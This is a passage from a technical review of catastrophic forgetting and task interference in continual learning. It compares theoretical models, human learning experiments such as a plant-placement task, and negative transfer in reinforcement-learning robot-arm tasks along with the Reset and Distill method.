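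The middle peak also appears in this model, but it is small and requires nearly identical readouts. With identical readouts, the error on task 1 is a²(1 − a)², which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and largest at a = 0.5, where it is about 0.06. Once readout similarity falls below about 0.94, the peak disappears and forgetting increases with feature similarity across the whole range.

Hiratani tested the predictions on handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels between tasks left performance on the old task high, but changing the answers pushed both transfer and retention below the level of an untrained network. In these formulas, task 2 is harmed only at the start of training, since the model has unlimited examples and eventually learns the task perfectly.

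Giving each task its own random half of the inputs halves the effective feature similarity, which reduces interference but also reduces useful transfer. For tasks with the same features and unrelated readouts, the error on task 1 falls from 2 to 0.31. For two identical tasks, the error at the start of the second one rises from 0 to 0.25. Hiratani reduced this loss of transfer with a short test at the start of the new task. The better the old subset of inputs did on the test, the more likely the network was to keep it instead of drawing a new one.

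### How similar the targets have to be

With limited data, the network may never recover from a bad start. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, compare a network trained on task A and then task B with one trained on B alone. They study very wide networks whose weights move so little during training that they behave like linear models with fixed features. Both tasks draw inputs from the same source and share a head, and ρ is the correlation between their target functions. When A has far more examples than B,

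error on B after A ÷ error on B from scratch ≈ 2(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.8, learning A first cuts the error on B to 40% of a fresh network's. At ρ = 0.5 it makes no difference, and at ρ = 0 it doubles the error. A network that has learned A perfectly has to learn the difference between the two targets, while a fresh network has to learn B's target itself. The difference is larger than B's target when ρ is below 0.5. Hiratani's first formula also gives 2(1 − b) when the features are identical, so harm to the new task begins at the same point in both models.

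For other amounts of data, Karakida and Akaho prove that the first task always does harm if ρ is below √γ/(1 + √γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the network and the number of examples in A. This threshold is always below one half, and the first task can also do harm when ρ is above it.

Small differences between the tasks harm the old task, A, much more than the new one, B. With plentiful data for both tasks, the network ends up computing B's target almost exactly, and its error on A settles at 2(1 − ρ) times that of an untrained network, where ρ measures how similar the two targets are. At ρ = 0.95 that is 10%. The error on A was close to zero before the switch to B, so even a slight difference between the targets causes forgetting, and more data for B will not remove it.

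Even when both tasks have the same target, interference depends on how many examples each task has. If they have equally many, the second round of training improves the network, and it does better than the average of two networks trained separately. If the first set is much smaller than the second, training on both leaves the network worse off than training on the second set alone. If the second set is much smaller, the network partly forgets a target it is still being trained on. Karakida and Akaho saw the same rise and fall in error when they trained ordinary networks on 10,000 digits or photographs and then on a series of smaller batches.

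### Shared and separate heads in wide networks

*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) presents a theory for deep networks with shared or separate heads. With a shared head, the network forgets more when the tasks' inputs are more similar and less when their rules (the mappings from input to answer) are more similar. Over a long sequence, input similarity mostly determines how fast the network forgets the first task, and rule similarity determines how much it eventually loses. Deeper networks represent the inputs of different tasks less similarly, so they forget more slowly, although they sometimes lose more in the end.

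Shan and colleagues measured harm to a new task by taking images for two tasks from the same source and changing some of the labels in the second. Learning the first task helped only when they changed very few labels. When they changed more, the network did worse on the second task than a network that had learned it alone.

Separate heads remove the direct conflict between rules. In an infinitely wide network they can remove all interference, because the network can leave its random hidden layers as they are and train only a new head for each task. It then transfers nothing either. In a network of limited width, what happens depends on the number of training examples per hidden unit. Shan and colleagues analysed this case with a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights:

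- Below one example per unit, a new head is enough to fit the second task. The hidden layers stay fixed and the network forgets nothing, though its error on new examples of the second task soars as the number approaches one.
- Above one, the hidden layers have to change. Up to a critical number of examples per unit, the changes do not affect the old head's answers, so the network still forgets nothing. It fits the training examples of the second task but fails completely on new ones.
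- Beyond the critical number, the network generalises on the second task again and partly forgets the first.

Shan and colleagues call the failure in the middle range "catastrophic anterograde interference", meaning that earlier learning completely blocks new learning. The range is narrow only if the tasks have both similar inputs and similar rules, so dissimilar tasks are the most at risk. A weaker penalty lets the network learn the second task better but makes it forget more of the first. Giving each task its own head separates the tasks less than giving each its own module, because the new task still has to use hidden layers that an old task has shaped.

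### What "similar" means in each model

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what varies and whether the tasks share a head.

| Model | What varies | Head | Old task suffers most | New task suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Direction of one hidden unit | Separate | At intermediate similarity | Late in training, unless the tasks are nearly unrelated |
| Hiratani | Features and readout | Shared | With similar features and different readouts | If readout similarity is under half of feature similarity |
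| Karakida and Akaho | Target, with the same inputs | Shared | The less similar the targets; any difference hurts when data are plentiful | Below a similarity of ½, if the first task has far more data |
| Shan and colleagues | Inputs and rule | Shared | With similar inputs and different rules | If the rules conflict |
| Shan and colleagues | Inputs and rule | Separate | Only above a critical number of examples per unit | Most easily if the inputs or rules are dissimilar |

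In all three shared-head theories, the worst case is two tasks that need different answers to similar inputs. With a separate head for each task, the readouts can differ without conflict. In a second experiment, Lee, Goldt and Saxe used much wider networks with separate heads, and varied feature similarity and readout similarity independently. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two similarities were about equal, not when the features matched and the readouts differed.

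How similar two tasks are to a network also depends on what it has learned to tell apart, so a person's judgement of similarity can mislead. In one experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, a network that had learned to distinguish two objects, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. In another, the first task had two animal classes and two object classes, and a second task about objects hurt the object classes more than the animal classes. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that the first network had no reason to represent animals and objects differently, so both second tasks were fairly similar to the first, and the less similar one did more harm. The four-class task forced the network to separate animals from objects, so later training on objects interfered less with the animal classes.

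### Difficulty and order in longer sequences

With more than two tasks, the difficulty of each one also matters. In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) built 120 sequences of five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and another 120 from handwritten digits. They used a separate pretrained network to estimate each task's difficulty and the dissimilarity of neighbouring tasks. On CIFAR-10, the final error of two methods designed to reduce forgetting rose with the total difficulty of the sequence, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.69. On the digits, the correlations were weaker, between 0.05 and 0.41. Part of this relationship is expected, because the final error includes the error a network would make on a hard task even if it learned that task alone.

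Nguyen and colleagues then changed only the order of the same five tasks. Orders in which neighbouring tasks were less similar did no worse, and in some settings did slightly better (correlations between −0.20 and −0.26 where the effect was significant). In one order that looked easier because neighbouring tasks were similar, a method that penalises weight changes had high error on the later tasks as soon as it learned them, so the error came from poor learning rather than forgetting.

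Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, found that making neighbouring tasks as different as possible worked better than ordering tasks randomly or making neighbours as similar as possible. They had expected the opposite. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, analysed linear regression theoretically and likewise found that the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other early on.

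Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extended Hiratani's linear model to any number of tasks and derived two rules of thumb. Training should start with the least typical tasks and end with the most typical, and neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. For example, suppose tasks A, B and C have identical readouts, and the feature similarity is 0.5 between B and each of the others but only 0.25 between A and C. The theory gives a total final error of 0.20 for the order A, B, C and 0.07 for A, C, B. After A and C, the network already gets most of B right, so it makes only a small final correction that interferes little with A and C, whereas after A and B it still has half of C to learn.

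In Li and Hiratani's example, five tasks lie along a chain, and the best order gives about one seventh the error of the worst. Learning the tasks in their order along the chain is among the worst choices. Both rules also beat their opposites and random order on image tasks from three datasets. The first rule fails in the linear model when the tasks have little in common on average. Using either rule requires data from every task in advance.

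### Ten related tasks in one plain network

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image network, with no special protection against forgetting, on ten tasks. Each task was a yes-or-no question about pictures of coloured, textured shapes, such as "is there a red object?" They introduced the tasks one at a time, drawing half of the training examples from the newest task and half from all the earlier ones, and trained until the network reached 95% accuracy on every task so far. Each task appeared in each position in the sequence equally often, so results from the first position give a baseline for learning from scratch.

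In Davidson and Mozer's experiment, the second task took longer to learn than the first, and learning it severely disrupted the first. From the third task on, each new task took less training than the one before and disrupted earlier tasks less. By the last few tasks, performance on the first hardly dropped. To measure forgetting without practice on the old tasks, they copied the network at the start of each stage and trained the copy on the new task alone. The copy still forgot the old tasks, but more slowly the more often the network had practised them.

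An experiment with only two tasks would have shown interference in both directions and missed the later gains. The early interference also depended on how similar the tasks were. In the main experiment, all ten questions concerned the same property, such as colour. When the questions alternated between colour, shape and texture, the interference between the first two tasks almost vanished, and the later gains were about the same. Giving the network's first layer information about the current task prevented most of the early forgetting.

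These gains came with continued access to the old data, which separate networks would not have needed.

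## The same two rules taught to people and to networks

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and networks the same two rules in the same order and compared transfer and forgetting in both. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen had also compared how people and networks forget.

### Plants on a dial

The learner sees a fictional plant and marks on a circular dial where it grows in summer, then where it grows in winter. The correct position appears after each answer. Each task's rule is a fixed angle from every plant's summer position to its winter position, for example 120° clockwise. Learners have to memorise each plant's summer position, but once they have worked out the rule, they can find the winter position from the summer position just shown.

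Task A has six plants, each tested ten times in each season, for a total of 120 trials. Task B follows unannounced, with six new plants and another 120 trials. Its rule is the same as rule A in the Same group, differs from it by 30° in the Near group, and differs by 180° in the Far group. Task A's plants then return for 120 trials. Learners still see the correct summer positions but no longer the winter ones, so their winter answers show which rule they now use. Learners never see the correct winter position of one task A plant, so they can place it only by applying the rule, which tests generalisation within the task.

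Holton and colleagues recruited two samples of adults online, the second to replicate the first, and registered their main hypotheses and exclusion criteria in advance. After exclusions, 305 people remained (103 Same, 101 Near, 101 Far). Each person had a matched network that received the same plants, positions and rules in the same order. The networks went through each phase 100 times because they need many more examples than people do.

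The networks have 12 input units (one for each plant), 50 hidden units and four outputs, which give the cosine and sine of the summer and winter angles. They are linear, meaning that the hidden units pass on their sums unchanged. The weights carry over from task A to task B.

Accuracy is 1 minus the error divided by 180°. A perfect answer scores 1, an answer on the opposite side of the dial scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. The transfer score covers the moment of the switch:

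transfer = winter accuracy in the first round of B − winter accuracy in the last round of A

This differs from forward transfer measured against training from scratch. It is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means more transfer.

For the return to task A, Holton and colleagues subtract the correct summer position from each winter answer, which gives the angle the learner applied. They then fit two bell-shaped curves to these angles, one centred on rule A and one on rule B, and use the rule B curve's share as the score. The score runs from 0 for a learner who uses only rule A to 1 for one who uses only rule B. They call it interference, though it measures forgetting of task A. It also ignores the size of the errors, so a Near learner who has switched entirely to rule B scores 1 despite being only 30° off, which lowers accuracy by 0.17.

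### What carried over and what was lost

The networks applied rule A to task B's plants from the start. This worked in the Same group and lowered first-round accuracy by about 0.17 in the Near group, as expected from a 30° error. In the Far group, it was 0.94 lower than in the Same group, so these networks were placing plants almost opposite the right spot, far worse than guessing. After a plateau like the one at the start of task A, the Far networks learned the opposite rule, and the networks in all three groups finished both tasks with almost no error.

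When task A's plants returned, the Near networks placed them by rule B and had lost rule A completely. The Far networks used rule A again, with no sign of interference.

People showed the same pattern less sharply. Their accuracy at the switch dropped about 0.24 less in the Same group and about 0.18 less in the Near group than in the Far group. Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 1.33 and 0.93 for these differences, and researchers conventionally call values above 0.8 large. The networks' values were 85 and 63, but only because networks within each group hardly differed from one another. In the Far group, people's first errors on task B were spread widely around the dial, whereas the networks consistently answered on the opposite side.

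When the groups returned to task A, the Near group scored about 0.2 higher than the Far group on use of rule B (d = 0.53). The effect was about the same size in both samples (0.55 and 0.50).

That comparison leaves out 28 people whose answers during task B still fitted rule A better than rule B. The exclusion makes sense because someone who never learned rule B can't have lost rule A to it, but 21 of the 28 were in the Near group. Those 21 would probably have used rule A at the retest too, so including them would have narrowed the gap. They may also be evidence that learning rule A first made rule B harder to learn. About one in five Near learners seems never to have learned rule B, which was only 30° from rule A, compared with one in fourteen in the Far group. Some of them may just have answered imprecisely, since two rules so close together are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

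For most people, learning task A did no lasting harm to their performance on task B. Average accuracy in the last round was 0.81 on task A and 0.84 on task B in the Same group, 0.85 and 0.87 in the Near group, and 0.82 on both tasks in the Far group.

### Why the opposite rule did less damage

Because each plant has its own input unit, training on task B never changes the input weights of task A's plants. Only changes to the output weights, which all the plants share, can impair performance on task A.

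Holton and colleagues examined the hidden activity that each plant produced after training. In the Same and Near groups, activity for the two tasks lay in the same two-dimensional plane (an angle of 0°). In the Far group, it lay in separate planes at 90° to each other, and the number of dimensions the network used had doubled.

A 180° difference between the rules is a special case because it makes the targets orthogonal for two plants, one from each task, that share a summer position. The summer halves of their targets agree and contribute 1 to the dot product, and the winter halves contribute the cosine of the angle between the rules. For the Near group the total is 1 + 0.87 = 1.87 out of a possible 2, so output weights that suit task A are nearly right for task B. Gradient descent adjusts them slightly, which also shifts the winter answers for task A's plants. For the Far group the total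 is 1 − 1 = 0. The old output directions don't help produce the new targets, so the network has to develop new hidden features, which takes longer but leaves the old ones mostly unchanged.

An opposite rule is therefore more like an unrelated task than like the contradictory task in the two-weight model. The equivalent of that contradictory task would be to give task A's own plants opposite winter positions. The pattern agrees with the teacher-student theory, in which forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. Whether people's brains also separate dissimilar rules in this way is an open question, since Holton and colleagues recorded only behaviour.

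### Lumpers and splitters

The Near group's average combines two kinds of learner. At the retest, 38 of the 80 people in the analysis mostly used rule B and 42 mostly used rule A, with few in between. Holton and colleagues call the rule B users lumpers and the rule A users splitters, after Charles Darwin's terms for naturalists who merged species and those who divided them.

Lumpers lost less accuracy than splitters at the switch to task B and were better at placing the plant whose winter position they had never seen. They were worse at remembering the individual summer positions. At the end of the study, they correctly recalled whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half 75.5% of the time, compared with 90.2% for splitters. Lumpers seem to have relied on the rule, while splitters memorised the plants. If lumpers had just been trying harder, they should have done better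 on every measure.

At the retest, the lumpers' errors were consistent with a single rule that had shifted from A to B. The Far group's errors looked more like occasional confusion between two rules that people still remembered. Both kinds of error raise the interference score, even though the second kind does not involve forgetting either rule.

Holton and colleagues reproduced the two profiles by changing only the size of the networks' initial input weights. In a two-layer network, the change to an output weight is proportional to the activity of the hidden unit it comes from, and the change to an input weight is proportional to the output weights of the hidden unit it goes to. If all the weights start very small (random values with a standard deviation of 0.001), hidden activity starts near zero and the weights in both layers have to grow together. They grow along the few directions that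 the plants' answers have in common, so the hidden layer forms a compact representation built around the rule. Researchers call this the rich regime.

If the input weights start large (a standard deviation of 2), each plant produces a strong random pattern across the 50 hidden units, and different plants' patterns barely overlap. The output weights can learn the right answer for each pattern while the hidden layer changes little. This lazy regime makes it easy to memorise single plants, but a rule learned on some patterns carries over poorly to others.

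| In the Near group | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the switch to B | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on the plant with no winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on summer positions in task A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Share of rule B at the retest | low (defines the group) | high (defines the group) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

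The angle between the planes for the two tasks averaged 75° in lazy networks and 0.5° in rich ones. Lazy networks could therefore represent two similar tasks separately, but they generalised worse even within task A. Their loss at the switch was 0.43, which is close to chance, so learning the first rule helped them little with the second.

Holton and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, replay and separate modules. None matched the splitters as well as lazy training did, mainly because splitters also generalised poorly within a single task. But the networks match people only in behaviour, since the brain has no known counterpart to the size of a network's initial weights. One 35-minute session also can't show whether a person who lumps plants would lump other things.

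### One network or two modules

*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compares a shared network with a split one on the same 305 trial sequences. Both were recurrent, meaning their hidden units feed their activity back to themselves, here for two steps on each trial. The shared network had 50 hidden units. The split network had two modules of 25 units, one for task A's plants and one for task B's, with a common output layer. The researchers multiplied the initial weights by one of five factors from 0.001 to 2 and trained about 3,050 networks in all.

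When the initial weights were large, the shared and split networks performed about equally well. When the weights were small, the shared network learned both tasks but then did worse on task A at the retest, and its accuracy fell most in the Far group. Rule B also accounted for a larger share of its answers, for both Near and Far rules. The split network kept high accuracy on task A at every initial weight size and for every pair of rules.

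The split also limited forward transfer. The split network's transfer score was low and much the same whether task B's rule was identical, similar or opposite to task A's. The shared network's score depended strongly on the rules and was worst for opposite rules with small initial weights. Having a separate module for task B therefore prevented the wrong start that rule A gives a shared network, but it also removed most of the head start when the rules matched.

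Much of this follows from the design. In the equations that Korte and colleagues give, the inactive module receives no input and has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's sum), so its activity is exactly zero and its output weights get no gradient. The two modules share only four bias terms in the output layer, so the split network is close to being two separate networks and was never likely to forget much. It is more informative that a shared network with large initial weights did about as well without any split.

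The same reasoning raises a problem for the study's account of the hidden layer. Korte and colleagues report that in the split network the planes for the two tasks overlapped when the rules were the same, were partly separated when the rules were similar, and were most separated when the rules were opposite. But if each task activates only its own 25 units, the planes should be at right angles in all three cases. The behavioural results don't depend on this measurement and are easier to rely on.

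Korte and colleagues describe the result in terms of dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the hidden activity varies. Dimensionality fell sharply as the initial weights got smaller. They warn that scaling the weights also changes how training proceeds and how easily it can reduce the error in different directions, so the experiment can't show that low dimensionality itself makes modules useful. The shared network had 3,100 recurrent-layer weights and the split one 1,850, so the shared network's forgetting was not due to having fewer weights. The pattern held with modules of 6 to 50 units and with up to three recurrent layers. The benefit weakened when both modules received every plant, so part of it came from sending each task's input to its own module.

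Korte and colleagues' result for opposite rules conflicts with that of Holton and colleagues, whose small-weight networks kept rule A intact in the Far group. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because a slip toward an opposite rule lowers accuracy far more than a slip toward a similar one. Korte and colleagues also used nonlinear recurrent networks and scaled all the weights instead of just the input weights. Neither study isolates which difference matters.

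### Do people avoid interference?

Some experimental evidence supports the belief that people escape the problem. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked about 200 people to decide which pictures of trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden a tree's success depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how many branches it had. A picture showed people which garden they were in, but they had to discover the rules by trial and error. One group did 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other (blocked training). Two other groups switched gardens every 20 trials or every 2 trials, and a fourth switched at random (interleaved training). Everyone then took a test without feedback, in which the gardens switched unpredictably and the trees were new.

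The group with 200-trial blocks did best on the test, ahead of the interleaved group (d = 0.47) and the group that switched every two trials (d = 0.80). This group did better even on trials just after a change of garden, although it had practised only one change. In contrast, an image network trained on the same pictures reached near-perfect accuracy with interleaved training, but after blocked training its accuracy on the first garden fell to chance. Training the network first to reconstruct tree pictures, without any garden rules, reduced the forgetting but did not remove it.

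People still showed interference, as their choices depended partly on the feature that didn't matter in the current garden, though less so after blocked training. When each rule combined leafiness and branchiness, so that people could not easily put it into words, the four groups did equally well on the test. Blocked training still gave people a more accurate sense of each rule, but they made more random errors, which cancelled the gain.

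The two rules were also unrelated, since how leafy a tree was gave no clue to its number of branches. The experiment is therefore closer to Holton and colleagues' Far group than their Near group, and people in the Far group mostly kept rule A too. The networks differ more between the two studies, but so do their inputs. Every tree could appear in either garden and might need a different answer in each, whereas Holton and colleagues gave each task its own plants. In Hiratani's model, the combination found in the tree task, similar features with different readouts, is the most harmful case.

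*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* extends the comparison to stories. In the study, people read 200 short stories one sentence at a time and predicted what would happen next. The location in the opening sentence determined which of two patterns of events the story followed, but the readers weren't told this. Blocked training helped them learn the patterns, while simulated learners that kept a single model for both patterns did better with interleaved training.

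Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, found that similar tasks can interfere with each other while people are still learning them. Their volunteers predicted whether seeds would grow. For one seed the answer depended on the balance of water and light, and for the other it depended on the seed's position on a map. The two tasks had the same underlying pattern for one group of 27 people, and the pattern was flipped between tasks for another group of 27. Both groups practiced the two tasks interleaved. The group with the shared pattern got 60% of its training answers right, against 67% for the other group (d = 0.80), although the researchers had expected the shared pattern to help. On a later test without feedback, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

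Magnetic recordings of brain activity matched the change in performance. During training, the group with the shared pattern had similar brain responses to corresponding examples from the two tasks. By the test, their responses to those examples had become dissimilar, as the other group's had been from the start. The participants learned both tasks together, so the harm came from interference between the tasks, not from forgetting.

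Menghi and colleagues also trained networks on versions of the tasks whose inputs overlapped to different degrees. When the two tasks used separate input directions, a shared pattern made no difference. When the inputs partly overlapped, the networks learned tasks with the same pattern more slowly than tasks with flipped patterns, as people had. When the inputs were identical, the networks learned tasks with the same pattern much faster, because they did not need to distinguish between the tasks.

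Holton and colleagues found faster learning for similar rules. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because Holton and colleagues taught one task after the other. A follow-up experiment in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this explanation. When the two tasks had similar structures, interleaving them hurt performance, while blocked training improved it and helped transfer. But blocking helped only when people learned the water-and-light task before the map task, so similarity and the choice between blocked and interleaved training still don't predict the outcome.

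*Evidence that anterograde learning interference depends on the stage of learning* reports that training on one task can also disrupt people's learning of the next, and that the disruption depends on how far they had progressed on the first task when the second began.

These experiments show that people also experience some interference. But with blocked training on unrelated rules, they often keep the first rule in conditions where an ordinary image network loses it.

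### Limits of small tasks and linear networks

In each of Holton and colleagues' tasks, all the plants follow one angle, which a linear network with a single hidden layer can learn. The hidden activity of such a network is easy to analyse, but the network can't represent tasks in which the answer depends on a nonlinear combination of inputs. Holton and colleagues repeated the main behavioural tests with ReLU networks, whose hidden units turn negative sums into zero, and found the same effects. They leave deeper networks to future work.

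Giving each plant its own input unit also removes any resemblance between plants. Photographs resemble one another, as do sentences, so in an ordinary network a new task can change the features that old inputs use, as well as the output weights. This happened in Flesch and colleagues' image network, where most of the interference arose in the deeper layers.

The human experiment was simple and lasted only half an hour. Holton and colleagues note that people may consolidate memories over longer periods, partly by replaying them, and the session left little time for that. The experiment also had no group that learned task B alone. Task A can stand in for a first task learned from scratch, but the transfer score at the switch does not measure whether learning the first rule saved people time over the whole of task B.

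Two tasks are also a short sequence. In Davidson and Mozer's ten-task experiment, learning became easier only from the third task on, and a learner tested only on A, B and A again never reaches a third task.

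## Robot arms: when an earlier skill blocks a later one

Most of the learners so far saw the correct answer after each guess. In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives only a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Training adjusts its policy, the network that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent's training data come from its own attempts, so a poor policy also produces poor data.

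Robot experiments often train two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect if it takes a given action in a given state, and the actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly. In the simplest version that Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describes, each estimate learns partly from the next one:

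target for the current estimate = reward received + γ × estimate for the next state

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The target moves whenever the critic changes, whereas the labels in image classification stay fixed. Two common actor-critic algorithms are soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains on its latest attempts.

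Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the current version and compares joint and separate training on ten of the tasks. At each step the agent receives 39 numbers, including the positions of the joints, the gripper and the objects, and outputs four numbers that move the hand and work the gripper. An attempt lasts at most 500 steps. Training uses a detailed reward, but the final test measures only success or failure. All the tasks use the same input and output format, so one network can attempt every task.

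### Push-wall after sweep-into

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on three Meta-World tasks in a row for 3 million steps each. In sweep-into the arm sweeps a puck into a hole, in push-wall it pushes a puck past a wall to a target, and in window-close it shuts a window. SAC and PPO both learn push-wall and window-close from scratch, with success rates that Ahn and colleagues describe as close to 100%, though they later put push-wall at about 80%. After sweep-into, both algorithms failed completely at push-wall, but they then did much better on window-close.

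The agent was trained by sequential fine-tuning, so it was free to overwrite everything it had learned about sweeping. The failure therefore can't result from protecting what it had learned earlier, as it did when elastic weight consolidation kept the two-weight model from learning a contradictory task. Without that protection, the two-weight model always learned the new answer eventually.

The difference may come from the kind of feedback each learner gets. In the two-weight model, a wrong answer produced a large error that pointed toward the right one. An agent that keeps trying to sweep the puck learns only how much reward sweeping brings, and it may never try the movement that would bring more. Ahn and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause.

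### Which pairs do harm

To see how common the problem is, Ahn and colleagues chose 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch within 3 million steps. They sorted the tasks by the first word of their names into eight groups (Button, Door, Faucet, Handle, Plate, Push, Sweep and Window). They then paired the Plate, Push and Sweep groups with all eight, in both orders, which gave 39 ordered pairs. For each pair and each algorithm, they ran ten two-task experiments with tasks drawn at random from the two groups, 780 runs in all. They measured forward transfer in success rate.

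With SAC, Plate tasks interfered little with later tasks and were little affected by earlier ones. Push tasks also did little harm when they came first, but the agent struggled to learn them after other tasks. Sweep tasks interfered with later tasks and were harder to learn after other tasks. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC.

The Push results show that task order matters, even though the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. The dot product describes only a single small step. Over 3 million steps, the first task also determines which states the agent visits when the second begins, and these can differ greatly between the two orders.

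Ahn and colleagues attribute the harm to dissimilarity between the tasks, but they did not measure how similar the tasks were. To save computing, they grouped tasks only by name, and they warn that tasks in the same group may differ widely. Sweeping a puck into a hole and pushing a puck to a target look similar to a person.

The choice of tasks also biases the results toward negative transfer. If an agent nearly always succeeds at a task when trained from scratch, learning another task first can lower its final success rate but can hardly raise it. That rate would not reflect any gain in learning speed.

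The same researchers also found negative transfer in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies to control. In tests on 24 pairs built from seven tasks, PPO again suffered more than SAC. With SAC, learning to turn a fish upright rarely hurt the next task, but the agent often had trouble learning that task after another one. The conference version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds results on Atari games.

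### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

The failure might instead come from a general loss of plasticity. In work published in 2021 and 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described how this loss develops gradually in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on a long series of tasks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies loss of plasticity and forgetting as the two main difficulties of learning from changing data.

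Reinforcement learning is especially prone to loss of plasticity, which can begin during a single task. Several researchers attribute this to the critic's moving targets, which may worsen the network's representation. Others have found that agents overfit to their earliest experience and then learn less from later experience.

Ahn and colleagues argue that loss of plasticity cannot explain the push-wall failure. They checked four warning signs that earlier studies had proposed and tried a remedy for each.

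| Warning sign | Present during push-wall? | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Many dormant units, which hardly ever respond | Yes | ReDo, which resets those units |
| Low feature rank (the representation varies in few independent directions) | Yes | InFeR, a penalty that preserves the rank |
| Weights that barely change during training | No | CReLU, an activation function that keeps gradients from collapsing |
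| A loss that curves in few directions | No | Wasserstein regularization, which pulls the weights back toward the distribution of fresh random ones |

The signs conflict, and none of the remedies raised success on push-wall to near the level a fresh agent reaches. The agent also later learned window-close, which it should not have been able to do if it had lost its general ability to learn.

The conflicting signs are the weakest part of the argument, because none of them is a dependable test. Ahn and colleagues themselves cite a study in which feature rank tracked the loss of plasticity only for some kinds of reward, and dormant units mattered only in plain fully connected networks. The failed remedies are stronger evidence, but they rule out only four treatments, and a treatment can fail because of poor settings. *Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning*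 criticises the field's usual practice of tuning agents over their whole lifetime and then reporting results on that same lifetime.

Success on window-close is good evidence against a complete and permanent loss of the network's ability to learn. A partial loss could still leave enough capacity for an easy task but too little for a harder one. The 780 runs are the best evidence that the cause is specific to the tasks, because every first task lasted equally long and the harm still depended on which task came first. But some first tasks might reduce a network's ability to learn faster than others. A more direct test would be to train the network, after sweep-into, on arbitrary new targets unrelated to either task and compare its learning speed with that of a fresh network.

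Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) don't separate the two explanations. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, they describe negative transfer as a crucial factor in loss of plasticity. Ahn and colleagues' distinction is still useful, because changing the order of tasks might avoid the harm particular tasks cause, while fixing a general decline would require some way to renew the network.

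### Reset and Distill

Ahn and colleagues' own remedy gives up on reusing the old weights for learning. It uses a temporary learner for each task and one permanent policy that imitates all of them:

1. Give the temporary actor and critic fresh random weights, and train them on the new task with an ordinary algorithm such as SAC or PPO.
2. Let the trained actor perform the task and record a million states together with the probabilities it assigned to its actions.
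3. Train the permanent policy to reproduce those probabilities, and at the same time to reproduce stored ones from every earlier task.
4. Keep 10,000 of the new records for later rounds, then reset the temporary networks.

The loss in step 3 has two parts:

loss = mismatch with the temporary actor on the new task + mismatch with the stored records of old tasks

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second part is a form of replay that stores what the old policy did instead of the rewards it earned, so the permanent policy never has to learn from rewards.

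Ahn and colleagues tested the method on two sequences of eight tasks. They built the Easy sequence from pairs that had shown no harm in two-task runs, and the Hard sequence included six harmful pairs. ClonEx, the strongest competing method, also imitates stored records of old policies, but it starts each new task from the old weights. The PPO version uses only the imitation, without ClonEx's exploration method. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percentage points of success.

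| Method | Forward transfer, Easy (SAC / PPO) | Forward transfer, Hard (SAC / PPO) | Forgetting, Hard (SAC / PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | −10 / −38 | −50 / −62 | 50 / 33 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −7 / −54 | −46 / −68 | 51 / 28 |
| ClonEx | −6 / −43 | −51 / −61 | 0 / 4 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −12 / −8 | −50 / −46 | 0 / −1 |
| Reset and Distill | 0 / +3 | −4 / +3 | 1 / 3 |

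ClonEx forgot almost nothing on the Hard sequence, but it learned the tasks no better than fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting. PPO seems to forget less than SAC when fine-tuned, but mainly because it learned fewer tasks and so had less to forget. Reset and Distill stayed close to the success of separate networks in both learning tasks and retaining them.

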